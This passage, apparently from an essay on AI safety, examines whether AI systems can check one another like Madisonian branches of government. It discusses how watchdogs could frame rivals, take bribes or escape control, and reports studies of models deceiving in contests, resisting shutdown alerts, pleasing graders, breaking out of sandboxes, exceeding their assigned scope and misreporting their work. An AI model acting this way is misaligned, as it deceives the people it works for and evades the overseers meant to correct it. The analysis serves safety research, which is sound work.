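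A larger penalty doesn't solve this. A penalty of 10 would deter the liar, but an honest watchdog would then need to be about 91 per cent sure that the judge would agree before it reported. Because the threshold is the same for both, a penalty can deter false reports and still encourage true ones only if the judge upholds true reports more often. In the example the judge upholds false reports more often, so no penalty works.

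Rivals have even more reason to make false reports. If getting rid of a competitor is worth another 3 to the accuser, an upheld report is worth 4 in total, and the threshold falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Brin's competitors would be in this position, because each would gain from the others' losses. A watchdog that doesn't compete with the workers has less reason to frame them.

Clymer and colleagues suggest delayed rewards as a partial remedy for AI systems that advise humans on safety. Developers could store the adviser's memory and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), then judge its advice again and reward it when there is better evidence. They could do the same for watchdogs. However, delayed rewards motivate only systems that care about the future, so a system trained to care only about its next reward would ignore them. Clymer and colleagues also accept that a strongly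 superhuman system might escape such incentives altogether.

### Human institutions as the rivals

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues start from the power that AI systems already have. When a bank freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it, the system affects someone's life whether or not it has any ambitions. They count an AI system as an actor if others treat its outputs as decisions, have to adapt to what it does and can't easily get around it.

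People can resist an AI system by refusing to use it, states by banning it or installing a kill switch, and enterprises by limiting its abilities or controlling its training data. AI systems can affect all three in return, but many of the listed examples, such as price manipulation and misinformation, are closer to abuses than to checks. The list does not include one AI system checking another.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would add Madisonian institutions. Local communities could veto the use of an AI system after an assessment of its effects. The system's authority to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it, and humans could override it when the stakes were high. Independent bodies could demand evidence and impose penalties, and AI could be barred entirely from some decisions, such as criminal sentences. Courts and other human institutions would act as the judges.

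An example from Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues shows how people can take power back from an AI system. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government abandoned it and returned to teachers' assessments. The algorithm could not resist. A system that could copy itself or bargain with officials would be much harder to remove, and the design offers no AI rival to help. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

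### Which designs pay in power

| Design | Competitors | What they can do to a rival | What an AI system earns | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin | Registered AI systems of similar strength | Expose it or refuse to deal with it | Memory, processing power, physical resources and the right to reproduce | Left undefined |
| Foresight Institute | AI systems, people and institutions | Refuse its services or win its customers | Income from trade | Each customer |
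| Clymer and colleagues | Watchdogs and workers | Report it | A higher number, or resources | Human evaluators |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | People, states, enterprises and AI systems | Ban it, override it or refuse to use it | Nothing | Courts and oversight bodies |

Brin's design rewards AI systems directly with power. The Foresight Institute's does so indirectly, because a system can spend its income on more computers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues offer no reward and try to limit the power that AI systems already have. The police force could work either way. Clymer and colleagues discuss rewarding AI systems with resources, such as control of a large server after a few years of good work, but they point out that a system might spend its income on materials for a biological weapon. Some systems might also want so much that no safe reward would satisfy them.

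A developer can reward a system with power without knowing what it wants, since computers and money are useful for almost any goal. A numerical reward motivates only a system that has learned to care about the number, and the developer has to show that this training succeeded. Clymer and colleagues think training a system to care about a number may be easier than training it to behave well in general, because developers can specify the number exactly but not good behaviour.

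The disadvantage of rewarding a watchdog with computing power is that the power accumulates. A watchdog can use a server it has earned against the next rival or against the judge, whereas a high score doesn't make it any stronger. A designer who had to use computing power as the reward could lend it for a fixed period, on machines that humans can switch off. That would slow the accumulation, but a system that expected to lose the machines would have a reason to copy itself somewhere else first.

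## Whether an AI system that checks others must want power

The first main objection, that checks need AI systems that seek power, is easier to test in steps. Call an AI system a checking AI if someone has assigned it to watch, expose or resist other AI systems. The objection then runs as follows:

1. A check works only if the checking AI resists encroachment by other systems even when resisting costs it something.
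2. A checking AI will do this reliably only if it values its own power.
3. An AI system that values its own power would also gain by escaping human control.
4. Therefore, anyone who makes such a check reliable also gives an AI system a motive to escape human control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise holds only in some circumstances.

### The cost of resisting

The first premise is true of any rival that can retaliate. If A reports B's hidden copy, B may attack A's servers, accuse A of something in return or take away A's customers, and A can avoid this by keeping quiet.

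However, humans can reduce what a checking AI risks by reporting other systems. If it runs on isolated machines and does no business with the systems it watches, it has little to lose, so a weak motive may be enough. The premise that a checking AI must want power matters most when AI systems can hurt one another and humans can't protect them, which is also when an AI system that wants power is hardest to restrain.

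### Other reasons to resist

An AI system may resist a rival for reasons other than ambition. A human auditor may refuse to sign false accounts out of professional pride or fear of prosecution. Similarly, a checking AI might report a rival because its training made it care about a score, accurate reports, or the powers of one limited office. If developers can reliably produce any of these motives, the second premise is false.

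Checking other AI systems may not require much ambition. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith observes that many of the tasks involved in restraining an AI system are short. Looking for a hidden way into software, or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious, doesn't seem to require months-long plans.

An ambitious system is also a less reliable check than the premise suggests, because it can be bribed. Suppose A would get 10 per cent more computing power for reporting B, and B offers it 20 per cent more for keeping quiet. If A wants only power, it will take the bribe. Madison expected a president to defend the presidency because his interests were tied to that office, but a system that wants power of any kind will trade one kind for more of another.

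### When a wish for power leads to an escape

Carlsmith's framework helps test the third premise. He says an AI system "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that people didn't intend and that cause serious problems, and he lists three sets of conditions for this.

The first set of conditions concerns agency. The system must make plans, carry them out, and include going rogue among the plans it considers. The second concerns motivation. The system must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if using them would help. The third concerns incentives. Going rogue must look better overall to the system than its best alternative.

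Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has to weigh five things: how content she is with her present life (satisfaction, S), how much she wants the money and a life on the run (ambition, A), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition, I), how much she dreads a failed attempt (failure aversion, F), and her chance of success, p. In a simplified form, the theft is worthwhile to her if

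p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S.

Now apply the formula to an AI system that is thinking about escape. If A is 100, I is 10, F is 50 and S is 20, it gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. A scheme of checks can change several of these numbers at once:

| Change to the system's situation | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| It earns a good income, so S rises to 60 | 79% |
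| Its training doubles its ambition, so A rises to 200 | 29% |
| Both | 46% |

Rivals that would report an escape also lower the system's actual chance of escaping. The third premise is therefore true only in the weak sense that a system that values power would find something attractive in escaping. The objection then reduces to the narrower claim that a scheme which strengthens the wish for power must also make escape less likely to succeed, or less attractive in some other way, by enough to compensate.

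This condition is difficult to meet when the systems are very capable. If p is close to 1, failure hardly matters, and Carlsmith adds that a system with many easy routes to power can probably find one that doesn't violate its inhibitions. Even a slight wish for power may then be enough. He also warns that if people rely on other powerful AI systems as a check, those systems might join forces, or each might independently stop working for humans. A system that is trying to escape is no use as a check on the others, even if it has made no deal with them.

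### Where power-seeking comes from

An AI system might seek power for three different reasons, and a scheme of checks affects each of them differently.

An AI system that checks others might want power for its own sake, as some people enjoy giving orders. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's essay, treats this possibility as much less central to the usual fears about AI.

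More often, writers worry that a system would want power as a means to something else. This is the motive behind instrumental convergence, and it has limits that a love of power lacks. A system that only has to deliver a parcel by noon has no use for a server it would receive tomorrow.

Training might also make power-seeking a habit. Developers train AI agents to complete long tasks, many of which involve getting money, access or computing power, and the training reinforces whatever the agent did when it succeeded. An agent might then reserve more computing power than it needs "just in case", without any larger plan. If the habit were stronger, the agent might copy itself to another server, reasoning that its user would want it to stay available. This could happen even in a system that otherwise cared about people, but it is an unproven prediction.

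Short tasks and easily satisfied goals reduce the second kind of power-seeking but may not affect the other two. To prevent the habit, a developer would have to change what training rewards. That is difficult because a system that gathers resources for its user and one that gathers them for itself may behave identically during training, and rewarding the result strengthens both motives.

It therefore matters whether a scheme only rewards its checking AIs or also uses those rewards to train them. If A receives B's servers after a successful report and nobody retrains A, the reward affects A's behaviour only if A already wanted servers. But if a developer then trains A on its record of successes, A may come to want servers even if it didn't before. Selection can also produce this desire without any training. Brin suggested letting successful systems reproduce, in which case the systems most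 eager to gain computing power would tend to leave the most descendants.

### The theorems about power

If all sufficiently capable AI systems seek power whatever their designers do, then a scheme of checks doesn't create that danger. Several researchers have tried to prove something close to this premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the best-known attempt, a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021.

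The theorems are about an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total reward an agent would collect from s onwards by following the best possible plan. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much later rewards count, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. A state therefore has a lot of power if an agent in it could do well by many different standards. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of rearranging the rewards, and that it is usually best for the agent to keep its options open.

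Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running and settle in any of 99 others. If the 100 states have different rewards, the best state is among the 99 in 99 per cent of the possible ways to assign those rewards. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad argues that this is much weaker than the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. In the theorems, power means only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save whales has more power while running than after shutdown, but that doesn't show whether it would harm anyone. He also distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it by any means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

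His most ingenious objection replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside it, the agent might do nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the alternative has 99, the best state is in Dreamland in about 91 per cent of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy safety measure. Otherwise, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do, including whether they will resist shutdown.

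Thorstad adds that training doesn't choose among the arrangements at random. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street and hates the thought of robbing her didn't come close to having the opposite values. Thorstad (2024) also argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that theorems assuming nothing about a designer's choices show at most that the designer should exercise some judgement.

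These objections succeed against the theorems, but they don't show that AI systems will be harmless. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it answered no. He uses this as part of his evidence that language models understand what people want, but a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with access to servers and a deadline to meet.

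The argument also shouldn't reassure anyone who plans to train AI systems to compete for power. Thorstad's optimism depends on designers training their systems reasonably well and trying to avoid dangerous goals. If the values of AI systems depend that much on their training, a designer who rewards them for acquiring computing power has more reason to worry than one who doesn't.

### A dilemma for the designer

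If capable AI systems will seek power whatever anyone does, setting existing systems against each other adds little danger and is a sensible fallback. If they will seek power only when their training encourages it, a scheme that encourages it creates a new danger. Neither case gives a good reason to build ambitious rivals that would not otherwise exist.

A designer who doesn't know which case is the real one has to weigh them. Let q be the probability that capable systems seek power anyway. Suppose the scheme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by b percentage points if they do, and increase it by c points if they don't. The scheme lowers the overall risk if

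q × b > (1 − q) × c.

If b is 10 and c is 5, q must be above one third. If c is 20, q must be above two thirds.

Power-seeking may also be a matter of degree. Ordinary training might produce a mild tendency to hoard computing power, which a contest between systems would then strengthen, so the scheme would add to the danger it was meant to address.

The designer may not have to decide immediately whether to train ambitious systems. People can set up courts, inspections and protected reporting channels without doing so, and they can set existing systems against one another if signs of power-seeking appear. Waiting works only if those signs appear while humans can still respond.

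### How much power current models seek

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 steps per task. A task might be to create a user account that could only read certain files. A model that also gave itself full administrator rights would be seeking power, because the task didn't require them.

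Across 2,800 tasks, an AI judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases looked more like confusion than power-seeking, since it tended to start tasks that nobody had given it yet. In a separate test, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini to acquire extra privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The low rates are therefore unlikely to result from the judge missing obvious power-seeking.

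This is some evidence that current models rarely seek power unless something prompts them to, which would put a designer in the second half of the dilemma. But the rates leave out refusals to stop working, which Azarm and colleagues counted separately even though they list resistance to oversight among the signs of power-seeking. During the tasks, the researchers sent the models a security alert with the correct code and told them to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40 per cent. Both models questioned whether the alert was genuine. A model that obeyed anyone who quoted a code would be easy to hijack, but these models often didn't stop when their overseer told them to.

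The rate of flagged behaviour also rose with task length, from 1 per cent for tasks of up to five steps to 8.7 per cent for those of 16 to 20. No model in this experiment ran for days or weeks, and none had a rival.

### What training to win does to a model

Other experiments do involve competition. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over audiences with sales pitches, political campaign statements, and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate, or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

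The training worked at least modestly. In a test of the sales task, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. Harmful content usually increased too, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each kind of harm. A range gives the results of the two training methods.

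| Kind of harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3–1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4–2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9–30.0 | 23.0 | 24.5–25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0–7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.7–1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0–4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5–6.6 |

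Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, and Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled under one of the methods. Most of the other changes were small in absolute terms. Popularity and dishonesty did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, while Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in popularity.

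The experiment provides less evidence about rivalry than its subject suggests. Both messages in each training comparison came from the same model, so the training rewarded whatever pleased the audience. A model trained to increase sales with no competitor might have changed in the same way. El and Zou also looked for misconduct only in the tasks they had trained the models on, and none of the five harms involves gaining resources or avoiding human control.

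In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real contest by having six leading models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knew its own true abilities and costs, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, a bidder could reflect on what had happened and rewrite its own instructions, but its weights stayed the same.

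Even before this revision, the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, although they had not been given permission to deceive. Afterwards the range was 90 to 98 per cent, and the share of statements containing deception rose for every model. For GPT-5, that share rose from 64 to 78 per cent, while its share of contracts won rose from 6 to 48 per cent. When the researchers steered the models towards honesty instead, deceptive statements became less frequent, but Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session, averaging over five.

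The starting rates of dishonesty were so high that competition during the experiment can't have created it, though competition did reinforce it. Deceptive strategies that the models developed in one scenario also worked in nine new ones, where Gemini and Qwen won every contract. The misconduct therefore spread to other bids, but Ying and colleagues didn't test whether it spread beyond bidding.

A contest may be more dangerous if the loser faces shutdown. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested models in a guessing game under a simulated threat of shutdown. Deception reached 42 per cent for Qwen-3-235B and about 27 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o stayed honest. This matters for Brin's scheme, in which a system that loses its registration becomes an outlaw. But Azarm and colleagues found no such effect on power-seeking, which the judge flagged in 1 per cent of tasks when they threatened the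 models with termination and 2 per cent when they didn't.

There is better evidence that bad behaviour can spread from one task to another, but it comes from training that did not involve rivalry. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of unrelated questions, compared with none before. In some of these answers it said that AI should enslave humans, but it was only talking about power, not seeking it.

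In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models side with whoever grades them. They led models to believe that the grader would reward something that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. The tendency to side with the grader grew during trial-and-error training. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 per cent in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 per cent in a version that had learned to cheat for higher scores. A watchdog trained on a judge's verdicts might likewise learn to please the judge. That isn't power-seeking, but a system that cared enough about its grade might eventually find it useful to control the grader.

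Together, these experiments make it plausible that a contest would teach AI systems to deceive, but none shows that it would teach them to seek power. To test this directly, researchers could train one group of models to win computing power from rivals and another to do the same work without rivals, then give both groups tasks like those of Azarm and colleagues.

### Whether open rivalry makes ambition easier to police

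A defender of rivalry can reply that ambition is safer when it is visible. Systems that compete under published rules leave a record of what they asked for, what they received and whom they accused. Overseers who expect ambition will look for it, whereas a system that everyone believes is obedient may gather power unnoticed.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Azarm and colleagues tested, behaved as this reply would predict. In some runs, they told it that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. It often went back to fix earlier failures and wrote openly that it was doing so to get above the threshold. The judge found no attempt by Opus to conceal anything. But Opus had no rival to use these admissions against it, and a system that would lose its servers if a competitor exposed its ambition has much more reason to hide that ambition.

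The bidders in the experiment by Ying and colleagues did have a reason to hide things, and their rivals did little to expose their lies. When the researchers let bidders question each other's claims over several rounds, 80 to 92 per cent of sessions still contained a false claim, though the comparison with single bids is rough because a longer session gives more opportunities to lie. An auditor with access to the private facts could identify the lies. In private assessments written after free reflection, the bidders acknowledged all the deception that the auditor had found, but after the researchers had steered them towards deception, Gemini and Qwen acknowledged only about 70 per cent of it. Access to private information therefore did more to expose the lies than rivalry did.

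Open rivalry can make illegitimate ambition harder to spot. If no AI system may acquire servers, a single unexplained server is a warning sign, but if all of them earn and trade servers every day, somebody has to work out which of thousands of transactions was part of an escape. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable because, as Carlsmith notes, an AI system that runs a company can't be averse to every kind of power-seeking. But rewarding the checking AIs with computing power adds many more transactions to search.

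The reply is most useful for systems that are already ambitious. Letting them state what they want, and inspecting their records and reasoning, is better than punishing every admission and teaching them to keep quiet. The reply doesn't justify making a system ambitious so that it is easier to watch.

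## Tying an AI system's ambition to a limited office

Defenders of rivalry can answer the objection that checks require power-seeking AI systems by pointing to Madison, who tied a president's ambition to the presidency. An AI system might likewise be ambitious about one job and indifferent to everything else.

The Bill of Rights Institute's *Separation of Powers with Checks and Balances* points to a reason this tie might restrain officials as well as motivate them. The Constitution gives each branch its powers, so an official who wants to keep those powers has a stake in upholding it. This reason is weaker for an AI system. A president's order has force only because soldiers and clerks accept that he holds the office, but a server works just as well for an AI system whether it is licensed or stolen.

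### The difference between an office and power in general

Role-bound ambition is a drive to defend and use the powers of one defined office, and no others. Open-ended power-seeking is a drive for power with no limit of office, scope or time. They differ on five points:

| | Role-bound ambition | Open-ended power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| What the system wants | The listed powers of one office | Any resources, influence or freedom from control |
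| How far it extends | To the edge of the office | As far as the system can reach |
| For how long | Until the end of the term | Indefinitely |
| By what means | Those that the rules of the office allow | Whatever works |
| If the office ends | The drive ends too | The system looks for power elsewhere |

Suppose that A serves as B's inspector for a year. It may read the records of B's servers, and it must report any hidden copy of B to human investigators. If B's developer cuts off the records, A complains to the investigators until it gets them back, even if B offers it something to stop complaining. The scheme needs A to be that ambitious, but A doesn't ask for the developer's email, break into B's servers, or do anything to keep the job when the year is over. It also steps down if humans abolish the office halfway through the year.

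Limiting what A wants isn't enough. A system that wanted only the records, but would use any means to secure them, might disable B's developer so that nobody could ever cut off the records.

In an essay about AI systems with strange, inhuman motives, Carlsmith argues that developers should build systems that reject certain actions whatever those actions would achieve, much as an honest person rejects lying. He advises against trying to build systems whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue without limit, because a small flaw in such goals could be disastrous. He thinks the motives for rejecting actions can be imperfect, and quite unlike human ones, if they rule out dangerous behaviour in the situations the system actually meets. He concedes that a system with some long-term goal may still look for the permitted strategy closest to the one it rejects.

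His formula for going rogue shows how the two approaches differ. With the numbers used earlier, escape was worthwhile for a system if its chance of success was above 50 per cent. If the system cares so little about power outside its office that its ambition falls from 100 to 30, escape isn't worthwhile even when success is certain. If its ambition stays at 100 and training raises its inhibition from 10 to 60, escape is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 78 per cent. But the higher inhibition applies only to the methods that the training covered, so for a method that nobody thought of, the inhibition may still be 10 and the threshold 50 per cent.

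### Whether human officials defend their offices

The reply assumes that people who hold an office want to protect its powers. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson disputed this in *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005). Officials want things like re-election and the policies they believe in, and a larger or richer institution rarely helps them get these. Many therefore have no personal stake in the power of their branch.

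Congress illustrates the problem. Suppose that resisting the president would lose a senator 1 unit of political support and preserve powers worth 100 units to Congress as a whole. If all 535 members share the benefit equally, the senator gets about 0.19 units, and so does better by letting someone else resist. Members also sometimes give power away on purpose, leaving a controversial question to the courts because a vote either way would lose them support.

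Political parties further weaken the tie between politicians' ambition and their office. Levinson and Richard Pildes's 2006 article, *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, attacks the conventional view of checks and balances, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. Politicians depend on a party to win elections and appointments, so members of Congress from the president's party may gain more from his success than from defending Congress against him. *Separation of Powers Metatheory* quotes Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who also think Madison was wrong to assume that ambition would make officials support their institution's power.

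Alexander Hamilton, Madison's co-author, expected officials to care about their reputation, a motive that doesn't depend on having a share of the institution's power. In *The Federalist Papers No. 66* he relied on the Senate's pride, if not its virtue, to make it punish wrongdoing, and in No. 72 he called the love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds". An official who will be remembered for how well the office worked has a reason to defend it.

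Some officials have behaved as Hamilton hoped. John Ashcroft, attorney general under George W. Bush, and his deputy James Comey resisted White House pressure to authorise a surveillance programme they believed exceeded the government's legal powers. In 1946 Congress strengthened its supervision of the executive, and cut its committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate so that each had a clear area to oversee. More recent examples from Congress are hard to find, though, and loyalty to the institution seems to be stronger among judges and executive officials.

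Loyalty to an office can also go too far. Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, wanted to leave the presidency stronger than they found it. After the attacks of September 2001, their administration claimed that the Constitution let the president override Congress on matters such as detention and surveillance. The Republicans in Congress would probably have passed laws allowing much of this, so the administration didn't need the claim to get the policies. Role-bound ambition requires an official who will fight to keep a power but won't reach for a new one. Cheney fought to keep the presidency's powers, but he also reached for new ones.

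Madison had to work with the motives that politicians already had. A developer might be able to train an AI system to care directly about its office, and the system would not also have to win elections. But something like a political party could still form, because two copies of the same model in different offices may share goals that matter more to them than their offices do.

### Paying only for defined acts

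One way to impose the limit is to reward the inspector only for acts on a list, such as finding a hidden copy, preserving the evidence and filing a report. It would then get no reward for acquiring servers or harming B in ways not on the list.

But an inspector rewarded only for finding offences has a reason to invent them when they become rare, for example by planting a program that looks like a copy of B. Suppose B hides ten copies in the first year and then gives up. Investigators could detect the invention if the inspector kept reporting ten copies a year while independent checks found fewer and fewer. They could also have it inspect servers they know are clean and count the false reports. Rewarding inspections that find nothing would reduce the temptation, but it would also reward an inspector that didn't look.

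Somebody also has to interpret the list. "Records of B's servers" might at first mean usage logs, then the emails in which employees discuss the logs, and eventually the employees' phone calls. American presidents have gained authority by similar steps, because courts often treat what earlier presidents did as evidence of what a president may do. An inspector could build up precedents in the same way if it consulted its own past cases or if developers trained it on them. To catch this, overseers would need a record of the data and tools the inspector used under each rule. If the range grew from month to month while the rule stayed the same, the inspector would be expanding its own authority.

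Very exact rules would slow that expansion, but B could then hide a copy in a way the rules didn't mention, and the inspector would have no reason to check for that.

### Fixed terms and successors

Power that takes a long time to acquire is less useful to an inspector with a fixed term. However, Hamilton argued in Federalist No. 72 that a president who couldn't be re-elected would be more dangerous in some respects. A greedy one would take what he could while the job lasted, and an ambitious one would be more tempted to stay in power illegally.

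The same problem arises with bribes. Suppose the inspector earns 1 unit a month for a year, and B offers it 5 units to ignore a hidden copy. The inspector loses only its pay for the remaining months, even if humans are certain to discover the bribe and dismiss it, so the bribe is worth taking once four months or fewer are left. Clymer and colleagues suggest delayed rewards, but these would help only if the system cared about what it owned after leaving office, and role-bound ambition is supposed to rule that out.

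An inspector that wanted to extend its term might appear conscientious. It could open a large investigation in its last month, or leave its methods out of the handover notes so that nobody else could do the work. Overseers should watch for unfinished cases piling up near the end of a term, repeated requests to postpone the end date, and files saved in places where a successor wouldn't need them. They could also give several inspectors different end dates. If the pile-up moved with the date, the approaching end of the term would be the likely cause.

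A fixed term achieves little if the inspector can choose its replacement. Even without a formal vote, the inspector may influence the choice if developers train the replacement on its old reports, or ask it to grade the candidates because it knows the work best. If both systems are copies of the same model, replacing one with the other may do little more than extend the inspector's term. It would be a warning sign if the inspector's grades favoured candidates that resembled it, or if the replacement had the same odd habits. Using a replacement from another developer would reduce the danger but lose some of the inspector's experience.

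### Resource ceilings

A ceiling limits the computing power and money that the inspector controls. Humans can enforce it by controlling the machines, so it depends less on the inspector's motives than the other limits do, but it covers only the resources that someone counts.

An incident at OpenAI shows how a system can get around a ceiling on its own hardware. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in training, which was supposed to work without the internet, got through a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The agent gained access to another AI system without acquiring any servers, so it would not have exceeded such a ceiling.

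A fixed ceiling also becomes looser as software improves. If the computing power needed for a task halves every year, the same machines can do eight times as much work after three years. But if the inspector had a low ceiling and B had none, the inspector would eventually be too weak to check B. Whoever sets the ceilings must set one for each system and keep adjusting both.

If the inspector got around its ceiling, it might do more work than its machines could support or have unexplained network traffic. Overseers should also be suspicious if another company bought extra computing power whenever the inspector needed it.

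### Why computing power is a bad reward for an office-holder

Rewards like those Brin proposes conflict with a resource ceiling. Suppose that the inspector starts with 60 units of computing power, has a ceiling of 100 and earns 5 units for every report that the investigators uphold. After eight such reports it reaches the ceiling, and the ninth earns it nothing. The designer must then either raise the ceiling, so that it no longer limits the inspector, or stop giving the rewards that motivate it.

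The reward also makes a fixed term harder to enforce, because somebody has to take back the 40 units of computing power that the inspector earned, and the inspector can use them to resist. An AI system can use extra computing power to run more copies of itself, which a human official can't do with a saved salary.

Instead, the designer could offer a reward that is useless outside the office, such as a faster hearing for the inspector's complaints. The inspector can't accumulate this reward, and the next inspector can have it too. But it appeals only to a system that already cares about doing the job. Such a reward can therefore support ambition tied to the office but probably can't create it, so the designer still has to instill that ambition through training.

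### Whether current models stay within an assigned scope

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, but Jain said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects.

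One failure involved what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The other involved honesty, since the model didn't always tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. The second failure makes the first harder to detect. If an inspector misreports how it has used its powers, overseers need records that it can't alter.

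Jain said developers must find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A checking AI faces the same trade-off because it must persist when a rival obstructs it but stop at the limits of its authority. Training it to persist may make it less likely to stay within those limits.

These press reports don't show how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority. OpenAI's tests did find the problem before release. But Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), and according to Mint, many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. A developer that used a checking AI only inside the company would have to hold it to the same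 standard as a released model.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for, on targets outside their assigned scope. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it gets from someone else. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI did release, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran the tests entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, but they suggest that a more capable model can be worse at staying in scope.

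Other evidence is more encouraging. Azarm and colleagues gave models simulated administration tasks and found that most rarely took privileges they didn't need, although this became more common as tasks got longer. Carlsmith argues that people who count bad incidents as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases in which models behave well in unfamiliar situations. He thinks that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they are mostly pursuing recognisable aims such as being helpful or finishing the task, though a drive for power or survival might explain some cases.

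A system that wants to finish a task can still go well outside its authority. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. An inspector that is rewarded for its reports when judges uphold them would have a similar reason to investigate the judges.

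None of these models held an office it had been trained to defend, so the evidence leaves open whether role-bound ambition is possible. But it does show that models can exceed their authority without any ambition for an office. If a model exceeds its authority merely to finish a task, a designer should expect it to do so at least as often when that also brings it more power.

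## Checking AI systems without making any of them ambitious

A designer who doubts that training can keep an AI system's ambition within its assigned role could try to do without ambition. Something else would then have to prompt one system to resist another. If that resistance ends with a report to humans, the humans must also be able to act on it in time.

### Drexler's proposers and critics

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recommends building AI as a collection of services that each do a bounded task. One of his examples is machine translation. A good translation program needs to know a lot about chemistry, history and sport, but it uses this knowledge only to translate.

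He applies the idea to questions that are too hard for people and that a single very capable system might answer dishonestly. Suppose a government wants a plan for repairing the software in its hospitals, and one system proposes a repair with a hidden way in for attackers. Drexler has five measures to stop other systems from helping to hide the flaw:

1. Several different systems propose repairs, so people can compare them.
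2. Several different critics examine each proposal, and any one of them could expose the flaw.
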